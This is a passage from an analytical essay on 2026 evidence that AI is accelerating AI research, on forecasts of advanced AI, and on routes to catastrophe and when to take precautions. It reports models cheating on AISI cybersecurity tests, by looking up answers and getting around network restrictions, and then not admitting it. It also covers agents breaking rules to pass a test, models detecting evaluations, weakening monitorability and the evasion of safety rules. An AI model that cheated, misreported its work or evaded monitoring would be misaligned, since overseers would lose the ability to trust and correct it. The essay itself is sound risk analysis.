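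*Over eight months of progress in two* had considered a similar explanation when Mythos Preview appeared. It guessed that training the model took about 10^27 calculations, which is roughly on the industry's long-run trend but possibly above Anthropic's. If it is above Anthropic's, later models might return to a slower pace. TheZvi replies that a single jump is a plausible explanation for the public models alone, but not once the newer internal ones are included. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, adds that test scores were not METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the main part of its reasoning that Anthropic left readable. Shlegeris may be right, but a reader who sees only the public evidence has good grounds to take Ord's figure seriously, and that figure is still a speed-up.

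Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, by a writer who works at OpenAI, describes two kinds of doubt among other sceptics, including the researchers David Holtz of OpenAI and Seb Krier of Google DeepMind. One is that the public report lacks rigour, largely because of the redactions. The other is that spending on compute has grown even faster than Anthropic's capabilities and seems to be driving them. On this view, the gains come from higher spending, and AI research has not become more productive.

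METR's finding about training compute covers only part of this question, because companies also use compute for experiments and for running the AI agents that help their researchers. Those agents run on chips that the company rents or buys, so a company that doubles its AI labour also spends more on compute. It can therefore be true both that AI caused the speed-up and that more spending did. If budgets stop growing, a speed-up that depends on ever larger budgets will fade, but one that comes from better models needing less compute for the same work could continue.

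### Whether the speed-up can feed on itself

Better AI speeds up research, which produces better AI, a process called recursive self-improvement. In Rodriguez's example, two years' worth of progress takes one year, the next two years' worth takes six months, then three months, then six weeks. The periods after the first year never add up to more than 12 months. This shows how Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, could write that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year, if the acceleration compounds. The extrapolation rests on a single doubling of the pace, which is very little evidence for so large a claim.

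Whether acceleration compounds depends on how strongly each step in a chain of effects influences the next. Wu's model multiplies the steps' elasticities, where an elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a 1% change in another. Suppose a 1% improvement in AI speeds up research enough to produce a further improvement of *r*%, which leads to another of *r*²%, and so on. If *r* is 0.5, the improvements shrink each round and approach a total of 2%. If *r* is greater than 1, each improvement is larger than the last. Wu roughly estimated in September that this feedback loop was too weak for self-sustaining acceleration but seemed to be strengthening.

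Davidson divides the loop into three stages and considers what METR's findings imply for each. The first stage is much stronger than he used to think, because a modest rise in ability has recently produced a large increase in AI research labour. He learned least about the second stage, in which extra labour becomes extra research, because researchers also need compute to run experiments. In the third stage, research effort seems to produce somewhat more progress than he had expected.

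This is the main technical objection to runaway progress, and *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) states it in economic terms. If labour and compute are gross complements, meaning that more of one is of limited use without more of the other, then even unlimited AI labour might not help much. A simple formula shows how. Hold compute fixed, multiply research labour by *N*, and let *w* be the weight of compute. The pace of research then rises by a factor of

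1/(*w* + (1 − *w*)/*N*).

However large *N* becomes, the pace can't rise by more than a factor of 1/*w*. If *w* is 0.5, the limit is a factor of 2, and reaching 1.9 would take 19 times as much labour. If *w* is 0.2, the limit is 5, and reaching 1.9 would take only about 2.5 times as much.

Davidson argues that a roughly twofold speed-up rules out the tightest limits, such as the first of these, but not limits that start to matter later. METR saw no sign that shortages of compute, data or new algorithms would block progress in the next 12 months. However, its view of these limits changed several times during the review, and it isn't confident in the conclusion. On this evidence, a sudden stop in 2027 is unlikely, but it's unclear whether the pace will double again.

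### How forecasters get dates from the evidence

A simple forecast needs a milestone, an estimate of how far away it is and a rate of progress. Suppose the milestone is an AI that completes half of the tasks that take a person a working year, or about 2,000 hours. The September 2026 figure of 40 hours would have to double 5.6 times to reach it. This estimate assumes that the benchmarks are a reliable guide to real work. A forecaster who follows Naam might assume that real work is 33 times harder for AI than its benchmark results suggest, which adds 5 more doublings.

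| Starting point | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark tasks | Spring 2028 | Late 2029 |
| Real work 33 times harder | Late 2029 | Late 2032 |

Forecasters could reasonably disagree about both assumptions and still all expect the milestone by 2033. They would get a date in the 2040s only by expecting the trend to slow a lot or by choosing a much harder milestone.

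The AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published in November 2026, reports that all its authors now think AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow progress a lot. Previously, even the author who expected it soonest gave only a 50% chance that it would arrive before 2029. Two weeks later, DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg gave a provisional 65% chance that "Minimal AGI" will exist before 2028, according to Digg. Legg has defined this as an agent that can do the kinds of cognitive things that people can typically do.

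The Forecasting Research Institute polled a panel of experts and superforecasters in April and May. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives far later dates.

| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | Can replace the best human AI researchers | Probably 2027 |
| AI Futures Project | Beats top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
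| Legg | Can do the cognitive things that people typically can | 65% before 2028 |
| Panel's experts | Beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median 2050, if this century |
| Panel's superforecasters | Same | Median 2047, if this century |

Legg's milestone is much easier than the panel's, since a typical person knows far less about surgery or law than a surgeon or lawyer at the 90th percentile. The word "every" also makes the panel's date later, because AI must pass the test in even the last occupation. If AI had a 99% chance of passing in each of 100 occupations, and the chances were independent, it would have only a 37% chance of passing in all of them. The panel's medians would be later still if they included the possibility that the milestone won't arrive this century.

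The forecasts differ partly because they use different milestones, but also because the forecasters disagree about how fast AI will improve. Beating top experts at virtually all tasks is about as demanding as the panel's test, and the AI Futures Project gives it up to a 65% chance of happening about twenty years before the panel's medians.

The panel answered before GPT-6 Astra, METR's review and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so its dates may be too old to rely on. Superforecasters also badly underestimated AI's progress in mathematics after 2022. However, the AI Futures Project's main new evidence is the estimated speed-up at one company, and *AI 2027* overestimated the pace of progress in 2025.

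Several other forecasters changed their timelines at the same time. Before METR's review, Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* had put the chance of powerful AI by early 2027 at about 6%. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher there, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. He now says he was seriously wrong, and that METR's report greatly raised his estimate of the chance of superintelligence within one to two years. Shlegeris puts the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three.

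These updates don't independently confirm one another. They respond to the same report, and the forecasters can't see most of its key evidence. They also discuss their work with each other, and Cotra thanks Greenblatt and two members of the AI Futures Project for help with her post. If METR has mistaken a one-off jump for a faster trend, many of the recent forecasts will be too early for the same reason.

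## What rising ability means for danger, and whether precautions can wait

A forecast that AI will match the best human researchers by 2027 is about ability, and ability alone isn't enough to cause a catastrophe. The system also needs access to computers, money or people. Something has to direct it towards harm, whether a person's intentions, an aim it picked up in training or an error. The safeguards around it have to fail, and there has to be a physical means of hurting a very large number of people. These steps differ between misuse and loss of control.

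| Step | Misuse | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Access | A user grants it | The system gets more than its developer intended |
| Harmful aim or error | The user supplies the aim | Training produces it by accident |
| Failed safeguards | The user gets around the filters | The system evades monitoring and shutdown |
| Physical means | The user needs materials and skill | The system needs people or machines to act for it |

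If each of the four steps had a 50% chance of happening once the earlier ones had, all four would happen about 6% of the time. At 80% each, the figure would be 41%. So the danger depends heavily on whether rising ability also makes the other steps more likely. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) warns against using one such calculation for every kind of disaster, because different routes depend on different conditions. It also insists on separate evidence for each step, so an exceptional test score can't replace evidence for the others.

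Experts mostly disagree about these steps. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to extract the reasoning of guests on Lex Fridman's podcast. It paired optimistic and pessimistic arguments about extinction and similar risks, and 82% of the 9,182 pairs had incompatible conclusions. The two sides disagreed about forecasts and about what causes what, but rarely about present facts. LeCun, for example, expects personal AI assistants to block manipulative AI much as spam filters block junk mail. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy thinks controlling a superintelligence forever is as impossible as building a perpetual motion machine. One podcast's guests are not a fair sample of experts, but the finding helps explain why new evidence about today's systems seldom changes anyone's mind.

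### Slow adoption and limits on power

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor accept that AI's capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely. But they distinguish capability from power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. They think people can prevent very capable systems from gaining dangerous amounts of power, mainly by being careful about what they let those systems do.

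"AI as Normal Technology" predicts that people will be careful with AI because mistakes can do serious harm. It cites a review of about 50 uses of software that predicts how individuals will behave, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. Most still relied on simple statistical methods from decades ago. One more complex system, Epic's tool for detecting sepsis, had looked accurate in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, often a sign that the doctor already suspected sepsis. Even without such dangers, organizations change slowly. Factories took nearly 40 years to get much benefit from electricity because owners first had to redesign their buildings and reorganize the work.

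This argument doesn't depend on AI progress slowing down. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, a companion piece, Narayanan and Kapoor found it strange that disappointment with GPT-5 had won them new supporters. Their view is therefore compatible with everything METR has measured, and is a much stronger reason for calm than the claim that AI only produces text.

Slow adoption offers less protection against systems that are dangerous before anyone adopts them. The break-in at Hugging Face and the AISI incident both began during tests, and AI companies use their own models for research long before hospitals adopt them. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes the claims that adoption will be slow and that people can control AI without aligning it. Narayanan and Kapoor left military AI out of their analysis, although armies may accept risks that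 a hospital would not.

### Attackers and defenders

Criminals don't need to reorganize a factory to use AI. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a 2026 follow-up, Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that an attacker can skip the slow process of adoption. For misuse, they argue instead that the danger depends on whether a new ability helps attackers or defenders more.

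Their main example is software that searches other software for security flaws. For years, these tools have been far better than people at some kinds of search, and anyone can download them. Defenders have gained more from them than attackers have, partly because defenders have better access to their own systems and can fix what they find. But during the transition, in the early years of the internet, 15-year-olds could knock major shopping sites and search engines offline.

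Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that developers can prevent misuse by training models to refuse harmful requests. A model asked to write a persuasive email can't distinguish a marketer's request from a fraudster's. They would put most of the protection outside the model, in email filters, secure browsers and checks on orders of synthetic DNA. They call this approach resilience, meaning the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it.

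The record of software security is good evidence that defenders can catch up, but weaker evidence about how much damage attackers do in the meantime. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves say that schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies are poorly defended and will be at real risk. A company can fix its software in a day, but a small hospital may keep running the outdated version for ten years. A biological attacker needs materials, equipment and practical skill, which gives defenders several chances to intervene, but there is no equivalent of a software update to protect people from a new virus.

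### RAND's study of extinction

Michael Vermeer, a scientist at RAND, led a study of the last step, the physical means of harm. He and two colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, started with the hypothesis that no one could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try. Vermeer's Scientific American article *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* describes their findings on three possible routes to extinction.

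- **Nuclear war.** Even if an AI could launch all of the world's 12,000 or so warheads, the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter would probably leave survivors.
- **Disease.** A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could be enough to rebuild the population. But someone could probably design a combination of pathogens that killed nearly everyone it reached. The AI would then have to reach the communities that had isolated themselves.
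- **Climate.** Ordinary global warming would not be enough. However, a few hundred megatons of much more powerful greenhouse gases, less than the weight of plastic that people make each year, could make the whole planet uninhabitable.

The team concluded that extinction would be very hard to cause but not impossible. An AI would have to adopt extinction as an objective, gain control of the necessary physical systems, persuade people to help it and hide its actions, and keep operating after society collapsed. Today's robots are nowhere near good enough for the last of these.

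Persuasion could be an obstacle too. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will never be much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. If they are right, few people would knowingly help with such a plan. But a chemical company might make an ingredient for an ordinary fee without knowing what it was for.

Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* replies that the decisive step is humans losing control, because an AI would then have as long as it needed to cause extinction. This is a reasonable objection to any argument that relies on extinction being slow or laborious. But it assumes that an AI could take control and keep it, which is most of what the two sides disagree about.

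The study gives good reason to be sceptical about extinction but very little reassurance about catastrophic risk in general, because by its standard a pathogen that killed all but 800,000 people would not count as extinction.

### Whether AI systems would have harmful aims

Katja Grace's *Counterarguments to the basic AI risk case* (AI Impacts, 2022) examines why an AI system would have a harmful aim in the first place. The basic case is that superhuman systems will probably pursue goals, that those goals will probably be terrible for people, and that the systems will be able to achieve them. Grace lists gaps in this reasoning but allows that someone may be able to fill them.

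One gap in the frightening arguments is their use of the word "goal". They are about a system that always does whatever best serves its goal. Such a system would try to control nearly everything, since almost any resource might help. But a thermostat also has a goal in a weaker sense, and nobody expects it to acquire resources to keep a room at 68 degrees. Many useful systems could lie between these extremes, and their owners would have reason to keep them there, just as employers often prefer workers who follow the rules to workers who pursue the company's success in unforeseen ways.

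Grace also questions whether a small error in an AI's values would be disastrous. Eliezer Yudkowsky had argued that leaving out a single human value, such as our dislike of boredom, could ruin the future. Grace compares this to forgetting the nose when drawing a face. A child drawing from memory might do that, but an image generator trained on many faces almost never does. If AI learns human values as well as it learns faces, its mistakes may be small. A system with only short-term goals also has little reason to gather power, just as someone trying to win a timed chess game has little reason to stop and raise money for better training.

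Some of this still holds. Language models learn a great deal about what people value and usually behave accordingly. But Grace also described a possible future in which customers mainly wanted systems that turned one thing into another, like the early GPT models, and the market has since moved strongly towards agents. The Hugging Face attack also makes short-term goals less reassuring, since the agents seem to have been pursuing little more than a good test result. Still, breaking rules to pass a test is very different from trying to take control of everything, and the incident is poor evidence that systems are moving from one to the other.

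### Whether safeguards are keeping up

More capable models did not cheat more often than weaker ones when AISI put five leading models through 475 test runs each, according to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026). If they had, it would suggest that each gain in ability also brings more frequent misbehaviour, and so more danger. All five models sometimes cheated, for instance by looking up answers or getting around network restrictions. AISI concluded that this behaviour depends more on how developers train a model than on its ability.

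That is encouraging, because developers can change how they train models. But a more capable model can do more harm each time it misbehaves, even if it doesn't misbehave more often. AISI also warned that such models could find new ways to cheat or put more effort into hiding it. Asking models about their cheating isn't a reliable check, since they both described it and called it wrong less than half the time.

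Safeguards have improved as well. In December 2025, AISI reported that the time its testers needed to find a general way past a model's safety rules had risen from minutes to several hours between two generations of models. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* calls this a roughly 40-fold improvement. Several hours of work will put off a casual user but not a determined group, and the same report adds that the testers could still get past the safeguards of every system they tried.

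The evidence on monitoring is more worrying. Developers often use a second language model to review an agent's actions and written reasoning, so that they can block harmful actions in time. In May 2026, AISI predicted that the conditions this monitoring depends on would erode unless people intervened. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) tracked those conditions through AISI's tests of new models. In December, they reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many were weakening, some faster than they had expected.

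The safeguards have not all moved in the same direction. Sienicki and Sienicki describe a gap between what AI can do and people's ability to control it. Existing safeguards may have some margin to spare, so a widening gap does not prove that control has failed. But nobody has a good measure of that margin, and monitoring is one of the main ways to detect when it has run out.

### Overpopulation on Mars

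The claim that worry can wait is usually traced to Andrew Ng, who made his comparison with Mars in 2015 while he was chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu. People mostly remember him saying that evil AI might be hundreds or thousands of years away. In Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, he also gives a more practical reason. He didn't know how to work on the problem productively, just as nobody today could do much about pollution in a Martian city.

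Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, responds to the point about distance in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019). He argues that when to worry depends on how long a solution takes to prepare as well as on when the danger will arrive. If astronomers found a large asteroid due to hit the Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to start work. He also thinks Ng's comparison with Mars is wrong, because nobody is trying to move billions of people there, while companies are spending enormous sums to make AI more capable. He suggests that a closer comparison would be planning to move humanity to Mars without considering what people would breathe there.

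Russell is right about the logic, although his asteroid is certain to hit on a known date, and we don't know whether or when AI will cause a disaster. Narayanan and Kapoor use a less certain example, the asteroid YR4. In early 2025, astronomers gave it about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements then ruled the impact out. Narayanan and Kapoor class catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI causes disaster by acting against its makers' intentions, as the same kind of "speculative" risk, where the true risk may be zero and research could show that it is. But the astronomers didn't wait to take their measurements, and the uncertainty about misalignment is likewise a reason to study it promptly. Narayanan and Kapoor do want more funding for research on AI risks.

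Ng's practical point had some merit in 2015. Grace suspects that the worry about leaving out a single value made more sense in 2009, when people imagined writing down human values by hand, than it does for systems that learn from data. Some early work therefore addressed a kind of AI that nobody built. Ng's point is much weaker now that researchers can study dangerous behaviour directly, as AISI did in its replays of the Mythos 5 attack.

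### The missing fire alarm

Yudkowsky's 2017 essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* argues against waiting to act until the danger is obvious. It begins with a 1960s experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in forms. Of the students who were alone, 75% reported the smoke. When three students were together, somebody reported it in only 38% of the groups. If the three had acted independently, the figure would have been about 98%. Each student apparently saw the others staying calm and concluded that there was no emergency.

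Yudkowsky argues that a fire alarm is useful mainly because it lets people who may already suspect a fire leave without looking foolish. He expected no comparable signal for AI, because experts would keep disagreeing until very late and each new achievement would seem less impressive once people knew how it worked.

He also described asking a panel of researchers to name the least impressive thing that AI would definitely not do within two years. After a silence, one named scoring 80 or 90% on Winograd schemas, short puzzles about what a pronoun refers to. That forecast seems to have held, but systems reached about 90% in 2019, soon after the two years were up. Another suggestion was a robot unloading a dishwasher without breaking the dishes, which robots still have a lot of trouble handling.

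The events of 2026 mostly support Yudkowsky. In 2017, people might have thought that something like the Hugging Face break-in would be an alarm, but when it happened, they disagreed about whether it was a warning or just poor security. However, many people now express alarm in public, so fear of looking foolish can't be the main thing holding everyone back. Supporters of Yudkowsky's argument also sometimes forget that the lack of an alarm is not evidence of danger, and that someone could have made the same argument in 1970.

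### What waiting costs

Suppose a precaution takes four years to prepare, and nobody starts until there is convincing proof of danger. If dangerous systems have a 30% chance of arriving less than four years after that proof, the precaution has a 30% chance of being too late. If people will accept only a catastrophe as proof, the precaution will always be too late to prevent it.

Even a precaution started today could come too late. If it takes four years to put in place, and dangerous systems have a 30% chance of arriving within that time, it will be late in 30% of cases. Delaying the start by two years would raise that figure to 41%, assuming the same risk of arrival each year, so starting now would prevent the precaution from being late in 11 of every 100 cases.

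Whether it is worth acting before the proof arrives depends on the costs as well. Let *f* be the chance that waiting fails, *d* the chance that the systems then cause a catastrophe, and *H* the loss that the precaution would have prevented. Let *C* be the extra cost of acting early, and *V* the value of what people would have learned by waiting, such as how to design a better precaution. Acting early pays if

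*f* × *d* × *H* > *C* + *V*.

With *f* at 30%, *d* at 1% and *H* at $10 trillion, the left side is $30 billion. If acting early costs an extra $5 billion and loses learning worth $10 billion, it is the better choice.

Narayanan and Kapoor reject this kind of calculation. Insurers can price the risk of car accidents because there have been millions of them, but there is no such record for AI catastrophes, and personal estimates of their likelihood often differ by orders of magnitude. Vermeer calls forecasts of extinction "prophecies" that depend on untestable assumptions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *No, AI bots won’t extinguish humanity on their own* (2026).

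They are right that nobody knows *d*, but the formula can also show how large *d* would have to be for acting early to break even. The answers below use the same *f* and *H* as before.

| Extra cost plus lost learning | Chance of catastrophe needed to break even |
|---|---|
| $300 million | 0.01% |
| $15 billion | 0.5% |
| $1.5 trillion | 50% |

Someone who doesn't know whether the chance of catastrophe is 0.1% or 10% can still support a $300 million programme of testing and reject a measure that costs $1.5 trillion. The disagreement over the chance matters for the middle row. The break-even chances in the table are for a precaution that works. If it works only half the time, they double, and if it makes things worse, no chance of catastrophe is high enough to justify it.

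### What acting too early costs

Some precautions do more harm than good. In the 1990s, the American government tried to keep strong encryption away from criminals. It restricted exports, proposed that every product include a way for officials to read private messages, and criminally investigated a programmer who had released encryption software. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that the government later dropped these restrictions and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. If the restrictions had lasted, everyone would have been less secure.

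They similarly worry that rules limiting who may build or release powerful AI could leave a few companies in control. A flaw in one widely used model would then affect everyone who relied on it. They estimate that limits on access would keep dangerous abilities out of general use for a few months at most, because open models follow the leading ones closely. To gain more time, governments would have to control what companies and researchers publish.

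Early rules can also aim at the wrong thing. A regulator might inspect only models that took more than a certain amount of computing power to train. But the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) finds that models increasingly improve through techniques that developers apply after the initial training, so a rule based on initial training alone would miss much of that progress. Attention is limited too. The Los Angeles Times column adds job losses and environmental damage from data centres to the list of present harms that talk of extinction may crowd out.

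Governments that act too early may lock in measures that don't work, while those that wait for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma". Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, reply in part that governments can use evidence other than observed harm, including simulations, deliberate attacks on a system and the history of other technologies. They add that early choices tend to last, and cite the design of the internet. This is as true of unsafe systems that people have come to depend on as it is of bad rules.

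Some measures avoid most of the dilemma because they produce evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor support requirements to report incidents, protection for whistleblowers, early warning systems and openness about the riskiest AI. They expect these measures to help whether or not AI turns out to be a normal technology. They reject the trajectory argument's more alarming conclusions, but they don't think precautions can wait.

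### Commitments triggered by measurements

Another way to avoid acting too early or too late is to decide now what to do later. In an if-then commitment, a developer or government promises to have certain safeguards in place if a model reaches a certain level of ability. People who expect slow progress can easily agree to this, because they don't expect a model to reach that level soon.

Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, describing how they would manage risks as their models became more capable. Several companies also released new models with added safeguards that year. They added these without waiting for an attack because tests couldn't rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons.

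These commitments depend on good measurements, which are getting harder to make. Bengio and colleagues report that models more often detect when they are being tested, so tests before release might miss a dangerous ability. Most of the commitments are also voluntary, and a company that measures its own models has an interest in the result. For example, Anthropic reported being below a threshold that METR thought it might already have crossed.

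The trigger also has to come early enough. If ability doubles every *D* months and a safeguard takes *L* months to prepare, work must start by the time ability reaches 1/2^(*L*/*D*) of the dangerous level. The table uses the slowest and fastest of METR's main estimates of the doubling time.

| Time to prepare | Start at this fraction of the dangerous level (doubling every 7 months) | Start at this fraction (doubling every 3.6 months) |
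|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1/1.8 | 1/3.2 |
| 1 year | 1/3.3 | 1/10 |
| 4 years | 1/116 | 1/10,300 |

Suppose, for illustration, that systems become dangerous when their time horizon reaches 2,000 hours, about a year of human work. If a safeguard takes six months to put in place, work on it would need to start when the time horizon reaches between 630 and 1,100 hours, depending on the growth rate. No model has reached that range. If the safeguard takes four years, work would need to start at 17 hours at the slower rate or 12 minutes at the faster one, and the best models have already passed both.

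If-then commitments therefore suit precautions that a company can take quickly, such as adding filters or delaying a release. Slow precautions, such as negotiating a treaty or replacing the computers in thousands of hospitals, have to begin on the basis of a forecast instead. Much of the resilience that Kapoor and Narayanan recommend would also be slow to build, because it needs new laws, funding and cooperation between many agencies. They describe the American government's efforts so far as underwhelming.
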